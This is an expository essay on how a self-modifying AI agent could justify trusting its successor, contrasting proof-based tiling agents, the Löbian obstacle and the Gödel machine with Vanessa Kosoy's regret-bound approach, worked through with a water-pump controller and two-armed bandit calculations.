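# Regret Bounds Instead of Proofs as Grounds for Trusting a Successor Agent

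## The problem of trusting a successor, and what regret measures

An artificial agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to pursue its goals, needs some reason to trust the agent that acts afterwards. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment that studies idealized agents mathematically, call that later agent a successor in both cases. They have proposed several grounds for trusting it. In one approach, the agent must prove that its successor's actions meet a stated criterion. In another, which Vanessa Kosoy has done most to develop, researchers look for a learning algorithm with a proven limit on its regret, meaning the value it loses through not knowing its environment in advance. A third approach bases trust on expected utility.

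Suppose a program runs the pumps of a city's water supply and can overwrite its own code. It can keep its present code or switch to a draft version that searches many more pumping schedules before each decision. It cannot work out in advance every choice the new version would make, because if it could, it could make those choices itself and would gain nothing by switching. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue more generally, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that a parent agent that could check what its successor would do in all scenarios would already know the successor's actions, so the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had earlier named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that respects this principle has to judge its successor by abstract reasoning, without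 a list of particular actions.

Trial runs give only limited grounds for trusting a successor. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting design used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this design in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant to the task. Similarly, a new pump controller with a perfect record in simulation could come across something in the real network that the simulator left out, and a more powerful search is, if anything, more likely to do so.

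### One question in three forms

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, gives reasons to think that replacing one's own code is not a rare problem for agents. Someone playing a video game is outside the game and can treat himself as fixed while he works out the rules. An agent in the physical world is made of the same material as its surroundings, and its parts can change, so from its present standpoint its future self is part of the environment.

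The pump program could overwrite its code, or start a new program on another machine and hand over the controls. It could also leave its code alone and keep learning for ten years, by which time its stored experience would lead it to decisions it cannot now foresee. In each case, the value of what it does today depends on a later computation that it cannot run in advance. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. The two seem more different to humans because humans constantly change themselves but physically cannot copy themselves.

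Ordinary planning already involves trust of this sort. Someone who plans a driving route through an unfamiliar city does not plan every movement, but relies on a later self to supply them. Classical decision theory describes this reliance poorly because it assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Under that assumption, knowing that one's future self will act rationally is equivalent to knowing exactly what it will do.

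### Environments, policies and utility

The regret approach starts by treating the agent and its environment as separate systems that exchange signals in turn. This greatly simplifies a problem about agents that are part of their world, but it allows exact definitions. A 2025 essay, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, presents these definitions using the example of a bird that steps on levers to get seeds.

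At each step the agent takes an action (the bird steps on a lever) and receives an observation (seeds, or no seeds). The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible observation. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. Together, an environment and a policy determine the probability of every history. If the bird first chooses between two levers by tossing a coin, and the first lever yields seeds nine times in ten, then the history "first lever, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Because a policy includes a response to every history, even those that never occur, a theorem about a policy covers everything the agent would do.

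To compare courses of events, Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives each step a reward between 0 and 1 and defines the utility of the whole as

U = (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how fast later rewards lose weight. The factor 1 − γ in front scales the total so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a utility of exactly 1. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight and the first 300 about 95%. The effective horizon, the stretch of future that carries most of the weight, is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 in this case. As γ approaches 1, the effective horizon grows without limit.

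### Regret and regret bounds

Regret compares a policy with the best policy for the same environment, one that somebody could choose only with full knowledge of the environment's probabilities. Kosoy defines it as

Reg(π, μ, γ) = EU\*(μ, γ) − EU(π, μ, γ)

Here EU(π, μ, γ) is the expected utility of policy π in environment μ, and EU\*(μ, γ) is the highest expected utility that any policy attains there. Regret is never negative and, on the utility scale above, never exceeds 1. It does not depend on luck, because the ideal policy is based on each lever's odds of giving a reward and not on the outcome of the next press. A bird that presses the best lever and gets nothing therefore has zero regret.

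A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret. A worst-case bound holds in every environment of a stated class, while a Bayesian bound holds on average over a prior, which assigns probabilities to the environments before any observation. Since regret is never negative, an average of at most b over N equally probable environments means that regret in any one of them is at most N × b. Kosoy notes that a Bayesian bound therefore implies a worst-case bound N times as large. For example, an average of at most 0.01 over 10 environments guarantees regret of at most 0.1 in each. Over 1,000 environments, the guaranteed limit is 10, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

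An agent can therefore perform well on average over a rich class of environments and still perform very badly in the real one. Kosoy makes this point about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, an overview of her research programme. AIXI is by definition optimal on average over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, but it need not be optimal in any particular environment.

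### A bound at work on two levers

The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", is the simplest setting for illustrating a regret bound. Each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the player does not know and cannot change. For example, a bird might choose between two levers, A and B, which yield a seed with probability 0.9 and 0.5. If each seed counts as a reward of 1, each press of B earns the bird 0.4 less on average than a press of A.

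A bird that knew the probabilities would always press A, but one that doesn't know them might try each lever once and stick with whichever did better, choosing A in a tie. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, A fails on its trial and B pays, and the bird then presses the worse lever for the rest of its life. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per press for as long as it keeps pressing.

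Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, analyse a rule that avoids this, the upper confidence bound strategy. Before each press the rule computes a score for each lever, which is the lever's average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty:

score = average + √(α ln t / 2s)

Here t is the number of the current press, s is the number of times the bird has pressed that lever, and α is a constant greater than 2 that the designer picks. The bird presses the lever with the higher score. A lever's margin shrinks as the bird presses it more and grows slowly while the bird doesn't, so the bird eventually retries a lever that had an unlucky start.

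The limit on the loss comes from asking how the rule could ever select B. Set α to 3. If A's average plus its margin is above 0.9, if B's average exceeds 0.5 by no more than B's margin, and if that margin is below 0.2 (half the gap between the levers), then A has the higher score. A press of B therefore requires either a misleading average or a margin on B that is still 0.2 or more. Misleading averages of this size are so rare that the expected number of presses they cause stays below a constant, however long the bird goes on. B's margin, for its part, drops below 0.2 for good once the bird has pressed B more than (2 × 3 × ln n)/0.4² = 37.5 ln n times, where n is the total number of presses. At 0.4 per press this comes to 15 ln n. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's theorem puts the cost of misleading averages at no more than 3, so

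expected loss after n presses ≤ 15 ln n + 3.

For two levers whose payout probabilities differ by Δ, the general bound is (2α/Δ) ln n + α/(α − 2). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the bounded quantity pseudo-regret because it is measured against the lever with the highest expected payout, not the one that happens to pay out the most. Kosoy's definition uses the same standard.

The bird does not know Δ, but its expected loss has a limit that does not depend on Δ. The loss can never exceed nΔ, which is small when Δ is small, while (2α/Δ) ln n is small when Δ is large. The smaller of two positive numbers is at most the square root of their product, and Δ cancels out of this product. The expected loss is therefore at most √(2αn ln n) + α/(α − 2) for every two-armed bandit with rewards between 0 and 1.

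| Presses | Expected loss: try each lever once, then stick (gap 0.4) | Upper limit: confidence rule, gap 0.4 | Upper limit: confidence rule, any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 107 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 141 | 746 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 210 | 9,108 |

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step tends to zero. For the confidence rule with a gap of 0.4, the limit on the average loss falls from 0.107 per press at 1,000 presses to 0.0002 at a million. For the bird that tries each lever once, the average stays at 0.02. At 1,000 presses, the bird's expected loss is therefore smaller than the limit for the confidence rule, so sublinear regret alone doesn't guarantee a smaller loss over a short run. The limit is also well above the loss the rule would have if both averages equaled their true values. In that case, it would have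 pressed B only about 40 times by the thousandth press, for a total loss of about 16, compared with a limit of about 107.

The confidence rule does not depend on n, so it gives an anytime guarantee, one that holds for a single fixed policy at every horizon. This lets the result extend to discounted utility. Discounted regret equals 1 − γ times a weighted average of the running totals of loss, where the mean position of the weights is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Because the logarithm is concave, the effective horizon can replace n in the bound, and discounted regret is at most (1 − γ) × (15 ln(1/(1 − γ)) + 3). This bound is again 0.107 at γ = 0.999, where the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, and it tends to zero as γ tends to 1.

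### Learnable classes and realizability

Learning theorists use the same limit to define which classes of environments an agent can learn at all. A class H is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that

lim Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) = 0 as γ → 1, for every environment μ in H.

The designer must fix one family of policies in advance, and that family must succeed in every environment in the class. A class with a single environment is trivially learnable, because the designer can choose the best policies for that environment. The two-armed bandits form a learnable class, as the calculation above shows. Other classes are not learnable, because they contain traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which the first move is irrevocably right in one environment and wrong in another.

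The definition lets the designer tune the policy to a horizon known in advance, which is why *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the term "non-anytime learnable". It also sets no rate at which regret must shrink. In a learnable class, regret eventually becomes small in each environment, but the horizon needed may vary widely between environments. A regret bound gives an upper limit on regret for a given γ.

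A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every environment in the class a probability above zero, and a policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected utility averaged over the prior. The companion essay, *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, proves that if a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies for any non-dogmatic prior learn it. Suppose that these policies kept a regret of at least ε in some environment, at discount factors arbitrarily close to 1. If the prior probability of that environment is p, their average regret at those discount factors would be at least p × ε. But because the class is learnable, some other family of policies has an average regret that tends to zero and eventually drops below p × ε. That family would then do better on average than the Bayes-optimal policies, which contradicts the definition of Bayes-optimal. The argument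 fails if the prior gives the environment probability zero, since performance there no longer affects the average.

These theorems apply only to environments inside the class. The assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, called realizability, is hard to defend for an agent that is part of its world. *Embedded Agency* points out that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include every detail of the agent, so it could not fit inside the agent. In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy reaches a similar conclusion from limits on computing power. A realistic agent must find a good policy for each of its hypotheses with the computing power it has. This usually requires simulating them, and the real world may be too hard to simulate. Other agents add to the difficulty, because if Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, the computation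 never ends. A parent agent has the same problem with a successor smarter than itself, because it cannot simulate a world that contains the successor.

Some guarantees hold without realizability. A Bayesian predictor that starts with probability 1/1,024 on some hypothesis never falls more than 10 bits behind that hypothesis on a logarithmic score, whether or not the hypothesis is true. But this guarantee applies only to prediction. The optimality results for AIXI's actions that Demski and Garrabrant review all assume realizability, and Kosoy describes the theory of reinforcement learning without realizability as much less developed than the corresponding theory for prediction.

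### Two kinds of guarantee

The pump program can now ask for either of two assurances before it switches to the new version. If it relies on proof, it considers a particular action, such as opening a certain valve at noon, and needs an assurance of this form:

*For this action, there is a proof that the criterion holds.*

The criterion might be that the pressure stays above a safe minimum. If it relies on a regret bound, the assurance has a different form:

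*For every environment in the class, the total expected loss is at most so much.*

The proof covers one action, and the agent needs another proof for the next. The regret bound applies across environments, and individual actions affect it only through a total over time, averaged over chance. The bird could press B at any given moment without violating its limit of 107, and the confidence rule sometimes chooses B in order to learn.

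Regret bounds also rely on proof. The limit of 15 ln n + 3 is a theorem about the algorithm as a whole, which its designers prove once, before the algorithm runs. While running, the algorithm only computes two scores and compares them, without proving anything. An agent that relies on proofs about actions has to find them itself, within its own formal system. If its successor uses an equally strong system, the agent meets the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what such a system can prove about its own reliability. The designers' theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle because they don't need to foresee which lever the bird will press. They do need to choose the class of environments well, because if the city's water network lies outside it, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the pumps.

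## The case for demanding a proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the proof-based position in a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They refined it at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. Yudkowsky explained the reasons for the work in a 2013 forum post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves building agents that are very similar to it and share its goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on mathematical proofs can have this property.

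They did not intend their agent as a design for a real system. It reasons in first-order logic about a world without chance, and Yudkowsky concedes that this logic fits few real environments outside a computer chip. He compares the exercise to chess, where someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has little hope of writing a good program for a real computer.

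### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let T be the agent's theory, a set of axioms and rules of inference at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent follows one rule:

*Take action b only if T proves that b leads to the goal.*

The agent can also do nothing, which is harmless in this model. Suppose the pump program works this way. Its goal is to keep the water pressure above a safe minimum, and its axioms describe the pipes, the pumps and its own computer. It opens a valve at noon only if it has a proof that the pressure will then stay high enough. It can choose the valve opening as a candidate action by any method, even guessing, because a separate part of the program checks the proof.

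The program now considers replacing itself with a version that has the same goal, theory and rule but searches faster. The replacement is an action like any other, so the program needs a proof that it leads to the goal. Under the Vingean principle it cannot list the new version's actions and check each one. It has to prove something about all of them at once, and for this it can read the new version's code. The code sends no command to a valve without first finding a proof, so the program can establish the following:

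(1) *For every action b, if the successor takes b, then T proves that b leads to the goal.*

To approve the switch, it needs a slightly different statement:

(2) *For every action b, if the successor takes b, then b leads to the goal.*

The only missing step is from "T proves it" to "it is true." The researcher Benja Fallenstein says in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) that this step seems perfectly reasonable. The designers trust proofs in T, or they would have given the agent another theory, so there seems to be no reason the agent shouldn't trust them too.

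### Löb's theorem and the failed approval

The logician Martin Löb published the answer in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ" and read the arrow as "if … then". For every sentence φ:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

T can therefore prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can already prove. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

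The proof relies on a self-referential sentence. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, or "if T proves this sentence, then φ". It also uses three facts about provability. If T proves a sentence, then T proves that it does so. T can prove that modus ponens preserves provability. And T proves □φ → □□φ, so anything provable is provably provable. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ, and reason inside T:

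1. L → (□L → φ), from the construction of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → □□L, from the third fact.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because line 5 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
7. □L, because T has just proved L.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

If φ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. The theorem then implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

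For the pump program, φ is the sentence "b leads to the goal". To get from (1) to (2) by trusting T's proofs, the program would need □φ → φ for every action b that the successor might consider, including draining the reservoir. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that draining the reservoir keeps the pressure up, and the agent's rule would permit it. The program could instead prove directly that each action leads to the goal, but the faster successor was meant to do that work.

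This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even if the successor is an exact copy. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the modification. The program may open a valve today because it has a proof, but it cannot approve leaving the same decision to its copy tomorrow.

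### Partial remedies and their costs

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, build T+2 from T+1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T+5 can approve a successor that uses T+4, which can approve one that uses T+3, but the chain ends after five generations. Starting from an infinite level does not help, because a descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite) always ends after finitely many steps.

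Each successor also loses mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by fixed rules. Peano arithmetic can prove, for any particular height, that every strategy kills a hydra of that height. It cannot prove this for all heights in a single statement, but the theory one level up can. A parent that hands over to an agent with a weaker theory therefore gives up results it could have used.

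Another idea is to loosen the rule so that an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. From this definition, T proves that "provably acceptable" implies "acceptable". By Löb's theorem, T then proves every action acceptable, whether or not it is safe, so a proof of acceptability need not rest on a proof of safety.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that do work, in the sense that the chain of approvals never ends and no theory in it falls below the strength of T. In the first, they reverse the order of trust. The agent uses a theory T₀ with axioms about the reliability of T₁, its successor uses T₁ with axioms about T₂, and so on without end. In its simple form this scheme is inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can see this, so it concludes that its own theorems are true, and Löb's theorem does the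 rest. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore add a condition to each axiom of Tₙ:

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)

ψ(n) is the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than Peano arithmetic. A finite computation can check ψ(n) for any given n, so the agent can meet the condition each time it builds a successor. But if T is Peano arithmetic, T cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. T₀ therefore cannot show that raising all the indices is legitimate, and the argument that led to the inconsistency fails.

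T₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if ψ(n) held for every n. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF contains a contradiction. Very few mathematicians believe this. An agent built this way would approve an endless line of successors, but it would have a false belief about mathematics (assuming that ZF is consistent).

In the second construction, called parametric polymorphism, the theory has an extra symbol κ. It stands for some whole number, and the axioms do not settle which one. The added axioms have this form:

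κ > 0 → (if the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ)

The theory is consistent because the new axioms have no effect when κ is 0. By induction, κ can also be any larger number. The designers write the goal as safety for κ steps. If the successor proves an action safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude only that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. With some adjustment, this is enough for the parent to approve the successor, provided that κ is positive. Since κ can be as large as one likes, the designers, reasoning from outside the theory, can conclude that the agent is safe for any number of steps.

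The agent itself cannot draw this conclusion, and it isn't clear what κ would mean to it. A water utility wants its pressure to stay up tomorrow, not for an unspecified number of steps that could be zero. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe both results as technical workarounds for the obstacle, and say they only partly address the puzzle of how an agent can coherently trust itself. The constructions do show that the obstacle does not rule out tiling altogether.

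Later work changes other parts of the problem. Weaver lets the second agent think but not act, which reduces the question to whether the first agent can accept particular judgements. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Weaver finds the problem much harder if the second agent may also act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that do not always know whether they know something. Such agents lack the principle used in line 3 of the proof above, so Löb's theorem no longer follows. But the principle always holds when "knows" means "has a proof in a theory as strong as T", so an agent that relies only on such proofs cannot use this remedy. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers reasoners that form revisable estimates instead of proofs. It suggests that such a reasoner could plausibly trust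 itself, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, but does not prove this.

### Uncertain and limited agents

A real pump program would be uncertain about its pipes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their formalism only crudely to probabilities, and in the post Yudkowsky counts this among the deeper problems the draft leaves unsolved. Proof is monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate a theorem, so one part of the agent can propose actions by any method while another checks the proofs. Probabilistic reasoning lacks this property. A new pumping schedule may look safe given its test results and the pumps' age, but unsafe once the agent also considers a corroded valve. A checker that sees only the evidence submitted by the proposing part could approve a schedule that the full evidence would rule out. Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility therefore needs different tools.

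Fallenstein doubts that the Löbian difficulty will disappear just because agents use probabilities. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results on self-reference, along with Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt. Similar arguments apply to simple forms of probabilistic reasoning.

A separate problem is that an agent with limited computing power cannot find the best of all possible actions, so it cannot require its successor to do so. Yudkowsky considers satisficing, which means accepting any action above a fixed standard, too weak because the agent could approve a successor that barely meets the standard even if a far better one were available. A third criterion, from computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a Gödel machine, is to switch whenever switching is provably better than not switching. Yudkowsky finds this criterion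 underspecified.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applies the demand for proof to a program that can rewrite all of its own code. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the costs and rewards, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function such as expected future reward. The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a candidate program and a proof, until it proves a theorem of this form:

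*The utility of switching to this program now is higher than the utility of continuing with the present code.*

It then hands control to the new program, which may replace any part of the old software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal, in the sense that switching now is worth more than keeping the present code and continuing to search, counting every chance of finding a better rewrite later. The machine must prove this before it switches, so a small improvement that blocked a large one would not meet the requirement.

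The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it does not guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, however large. The search may also be slow. His initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques in proportion to their prior probabilities, so it may need up to about 1/P times as long as a technique with probability P would need alone. A technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 equally likely possibilities, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The resulting factor of 10²⁰ is the same however hard the problem is, so it does not affect Schmidhuber's claim that the search is asymptotically optimal.

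Schmidhuber also argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite covers all the later rewrites which that rewrite affects. The Löbian obstacle limits how the machine can obtain such a proof. If the new program will itself make rewrites based on proofs, and the machine can describe these rewrites only as "whatever the new searcher proves useful", then the machine again has to infer that what is provable is true.

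More recent self-improving systems often do without proof. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) contrasts the Gödel machine with programs that repeatedly edit their own code and improve on benchmarks without having to prove anything. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof for each rewrite with statistical evidence of improvement and limit the total risk of error across all rewrites. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a proof.

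### Why small risks add up

Yudkowsky's argument for proof in the post concerns long series of self-modifications, not just a little more certainty about each one. He wants no significant part of the total probability of catastrophe to arise independently at each self-modification.

If each modification fails with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one failure in n modifications is

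1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and n is one million, the agent's chance of avoiding failure is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 0.37. It therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once, even though each step looks very safe.

| Chance of failure at each modification | Total over a million modifications | Total over a billion modifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | almost 100% |
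| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.001% | 1% |

Fallenstein uses the figure in the bottom row. An AI would have a 99% chance of keeping its original goals through billions of rewrites if each rewrite had less than roughly a one in 100 billion chance of changing them.

Tests cannot establish a figure that low. If a new version passes N independent trials without a failure, the results rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/N. To reach one in 100 billion, the pump program would need some 300 billion flawless trials of every new version. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which the new version will work, which Fallenstein considers the greater difficulty. An early rewrite must have good effects even after the AI has become far more intelligent and has spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that beforehand.

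A long series of proofs need not be riskier than a single proof. If the axioms are true and the rules of inference are sound, every theorem is true. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reproduces a 2005 comment in which Yudkowsky wrote that in a consistent system a proof does not become less reliable as it grows from ten steps to ten thousand. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong in some way that matters. If an agent makes a billion modifications, each with a proof from these axioms, the total risk from this source is still 1%, the same as for a single modification.

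Yudkowsky demands a proof only for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the agent's goals, and only at certain stages of development. These changes take place inside a computer chip, which is close to deterministic. Fallenstein would likewise let an AI rely on experience with its image-processing algorithms, where it can recover from a mistake, but not with the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

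Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, questioned whether keeping the total risk bounded over very long periods required logic, since statistical processes called martingales can also do it.

### Whether careful reasoning would be enough

Luke Muehlhauser raised another objection while conducting the MIRI interview. He imagined a man who believes that, with enough time and computing power, he could modify himself many times and keep his goals just by thinking carefully about each change. If the man is right, there is a reliable alternative to formal proof.

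Fallenstein thought it fairly likely that the man is wrong. The changes people make to themselves are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and a self-improving AI would probably go much further. Muehlhauser gave the example of his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which greatly changed how he dealt with evidence, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept using the same learning algorithms. Fallenstein allowed that a human might succeed, but only with extreme confidence in every step, and expected such a person to get that confidence by proving theorems and having a computer check them.

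Fallenstein later asked Steinhardt whether an exact software copy of Steinhardt's brain could become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that the copy would either end up with very different values, stop working, or realize how much confidence each change requires and give up. Fallenstein said the Löbian obstacle would seem less important given a convincing case that the copy could succeed by ordinary reasoning.

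Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own and others' behaviour reasonably well without proofs, which suggested to him that some form of reasoning might be safe enough and not subject to Löb's theorem. He also argued from his experience of program verification that an agent can choose a successor that is easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every transition between groups that the successor might cause, and verify the resulting finite system mechanically.

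Fallenstein replied that this method works for a program whose design the checker understands. But the first agent in a long series has to trust the millionth, which much smarter agents will have built on principles the first one doesn't know. It can do this only through a general argument that each agent builds only safe successors, which requires assuming that the later agents reason correctly.

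This reply shows that the obstacle depends on whether an agent can check each successor in detail. An agent that can has little need for a general principle that T's proofs are true, but one whose successors will surpass it, as the Vingean principle assumes, needs something like that principle. Steinhardt objected that MIRI had offered no concrete system that ran into the difficulty. Fallenstein answered that nobody could yet write down any AI of general ability, whether or not it had this difficulty.

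One commenter on Yudkowsky's post reasoned that evolution had produced humans, who have no trouble with Löb's theorem, so ordinary AI development would probably avoid the problem too. Another replied that, by the same reasoning, nobody should have bothered to formalize logic, since people reasoned well enough before that. Human experience is also weak evidence about a billion successive changes to a mind's basic design, because no human has made such changes.

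### What a proof does not cover

A proof transfers confidence from its assumptions to its conclusion, so the assumptions need support from elsewhere. MIRI illustrates this with cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. The proof relies on the assumption that factoring is hard, which nobody had proved. It also left out some of what an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

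The model of the hardware can be incomplete in the same way. Proofs about encryption usually treat the computer as an abstract device, but a real one draws power and gives off radiation, and attackers have recovered secrets by measuring these. Fallenstein accepts that a proof about an AI would apply only to ideal hardware, or to hardware with a known limit on its error rate. For faults such as a cosmic ray flipping a transistor, Fallenstein would rely on error correction and probabilistic reasoning, which work when the designers know what kinds of fault to expect. These methods offer less protection against effects nobody thought of, like the signals from nearby computers that Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit picked up.

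Proofs written by people can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of its security, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. Mechanical checking removes most such errors, but it does not help when the criterion fails to express what the designers want. For example, the pump program might prove that a successor will keep the pressure above the minimum, and the successor might do so by drawing untreated water from a river.

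The designers could add water quality to the criterion, but they would then have to think of everything else that could go wrong. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this point about software in general. Verifying that attackers cannot interfere with a program is comparatively manageable, but verifying that the program will never harm anything else requires a formal description of every way the rest of the world could come to harm, including through a series of steps that each look innocent.

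MIRI concludes only that "If we prove it correct, it might work." Without a proof, in its view, a system as complex as a self-improving AI will certainly fail. The second claim is much stronger than the first, and it depends on the argument about accumulating risk. But all the proofs in a series share the same axioms. If the pump program's axioms give the wrong strength for a pipe, every successor that keeps these axioms inherits the error, and further proofs from them will not reveal it.

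## The case for a regret bound on the learning algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy also wants a mathematical proof before anyone runs a powerful AI, but in her approach the designers supply the proof, and it concerns the learning algorithm as a whole. She set out her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, in 2018 and restated it in her 2023 overview. She starts from AIXI and the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, and asks what these still lack as a theory of agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described MIRI's proof-based models as another attempt at the same goal, a mathematical account of what an agent is.

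Kosoy wants a proof for reasons close to Yudkowsky's. Humanity may get only one chance with a powerful AI, and without a theory it is hard to tell how far results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a collection of her notes, she writes that the one thing she would absolutely have to know in advance is that her AI is aligned. Her evidence would be a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had been checked by experiments and by sciences such as physics and cognitive science. Like MIRI, she does not expect a proof to give certainty, because its assumptions could still be wrong.

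### From intelligence to a theorem

The argument for a regret bound has four steps:

1. What makes an agent intelligent is how well it achieves its goals in an environment it does not fully know.
2. A regret bound states how well an algorithm does this.
3. If the bound measures regret by the utility function the designers care about, it is to some extent a guarantee of alignment.
4. The designers should therefore prove such a bound, and the agent does not have to prove anything about itself.

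Kosoy argues for all of this except the final clause, which is an inference from her position.

Her definition of intelligence leaves out how an agent works inside. She argues that people can only speculate about an agent's inner workings, but should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is, because they had some reason to study such agents in the first place. She therefore starts with the guarantee an agent should satisfy. She uses a particular algorithm mostly to prove that some algorithm can satisfy this guarantee, and is willing to discard that algorithm later.

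Kosoy thinks an agent needs to be more than Bayes-optimal, because a Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI may still do badly in the real environment. For example, an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell never lifts the arm, so it never learns that doing so is harmless. Kosoy also points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. To her, this suggests that intelligent agents have some guarantee that holds across many particular environments.

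A commenter on the 2018 agenda suggested instead that evolution tries out many priors and keeps one that suits our world, so its products could do well here without any guarantee elsewhere. The commenter granted that this does not explain why a simple prior that works in our universe exists at all. The human example therefore gives Kosoy's view some support, but it does not establish that intelligence requires a regret bound.

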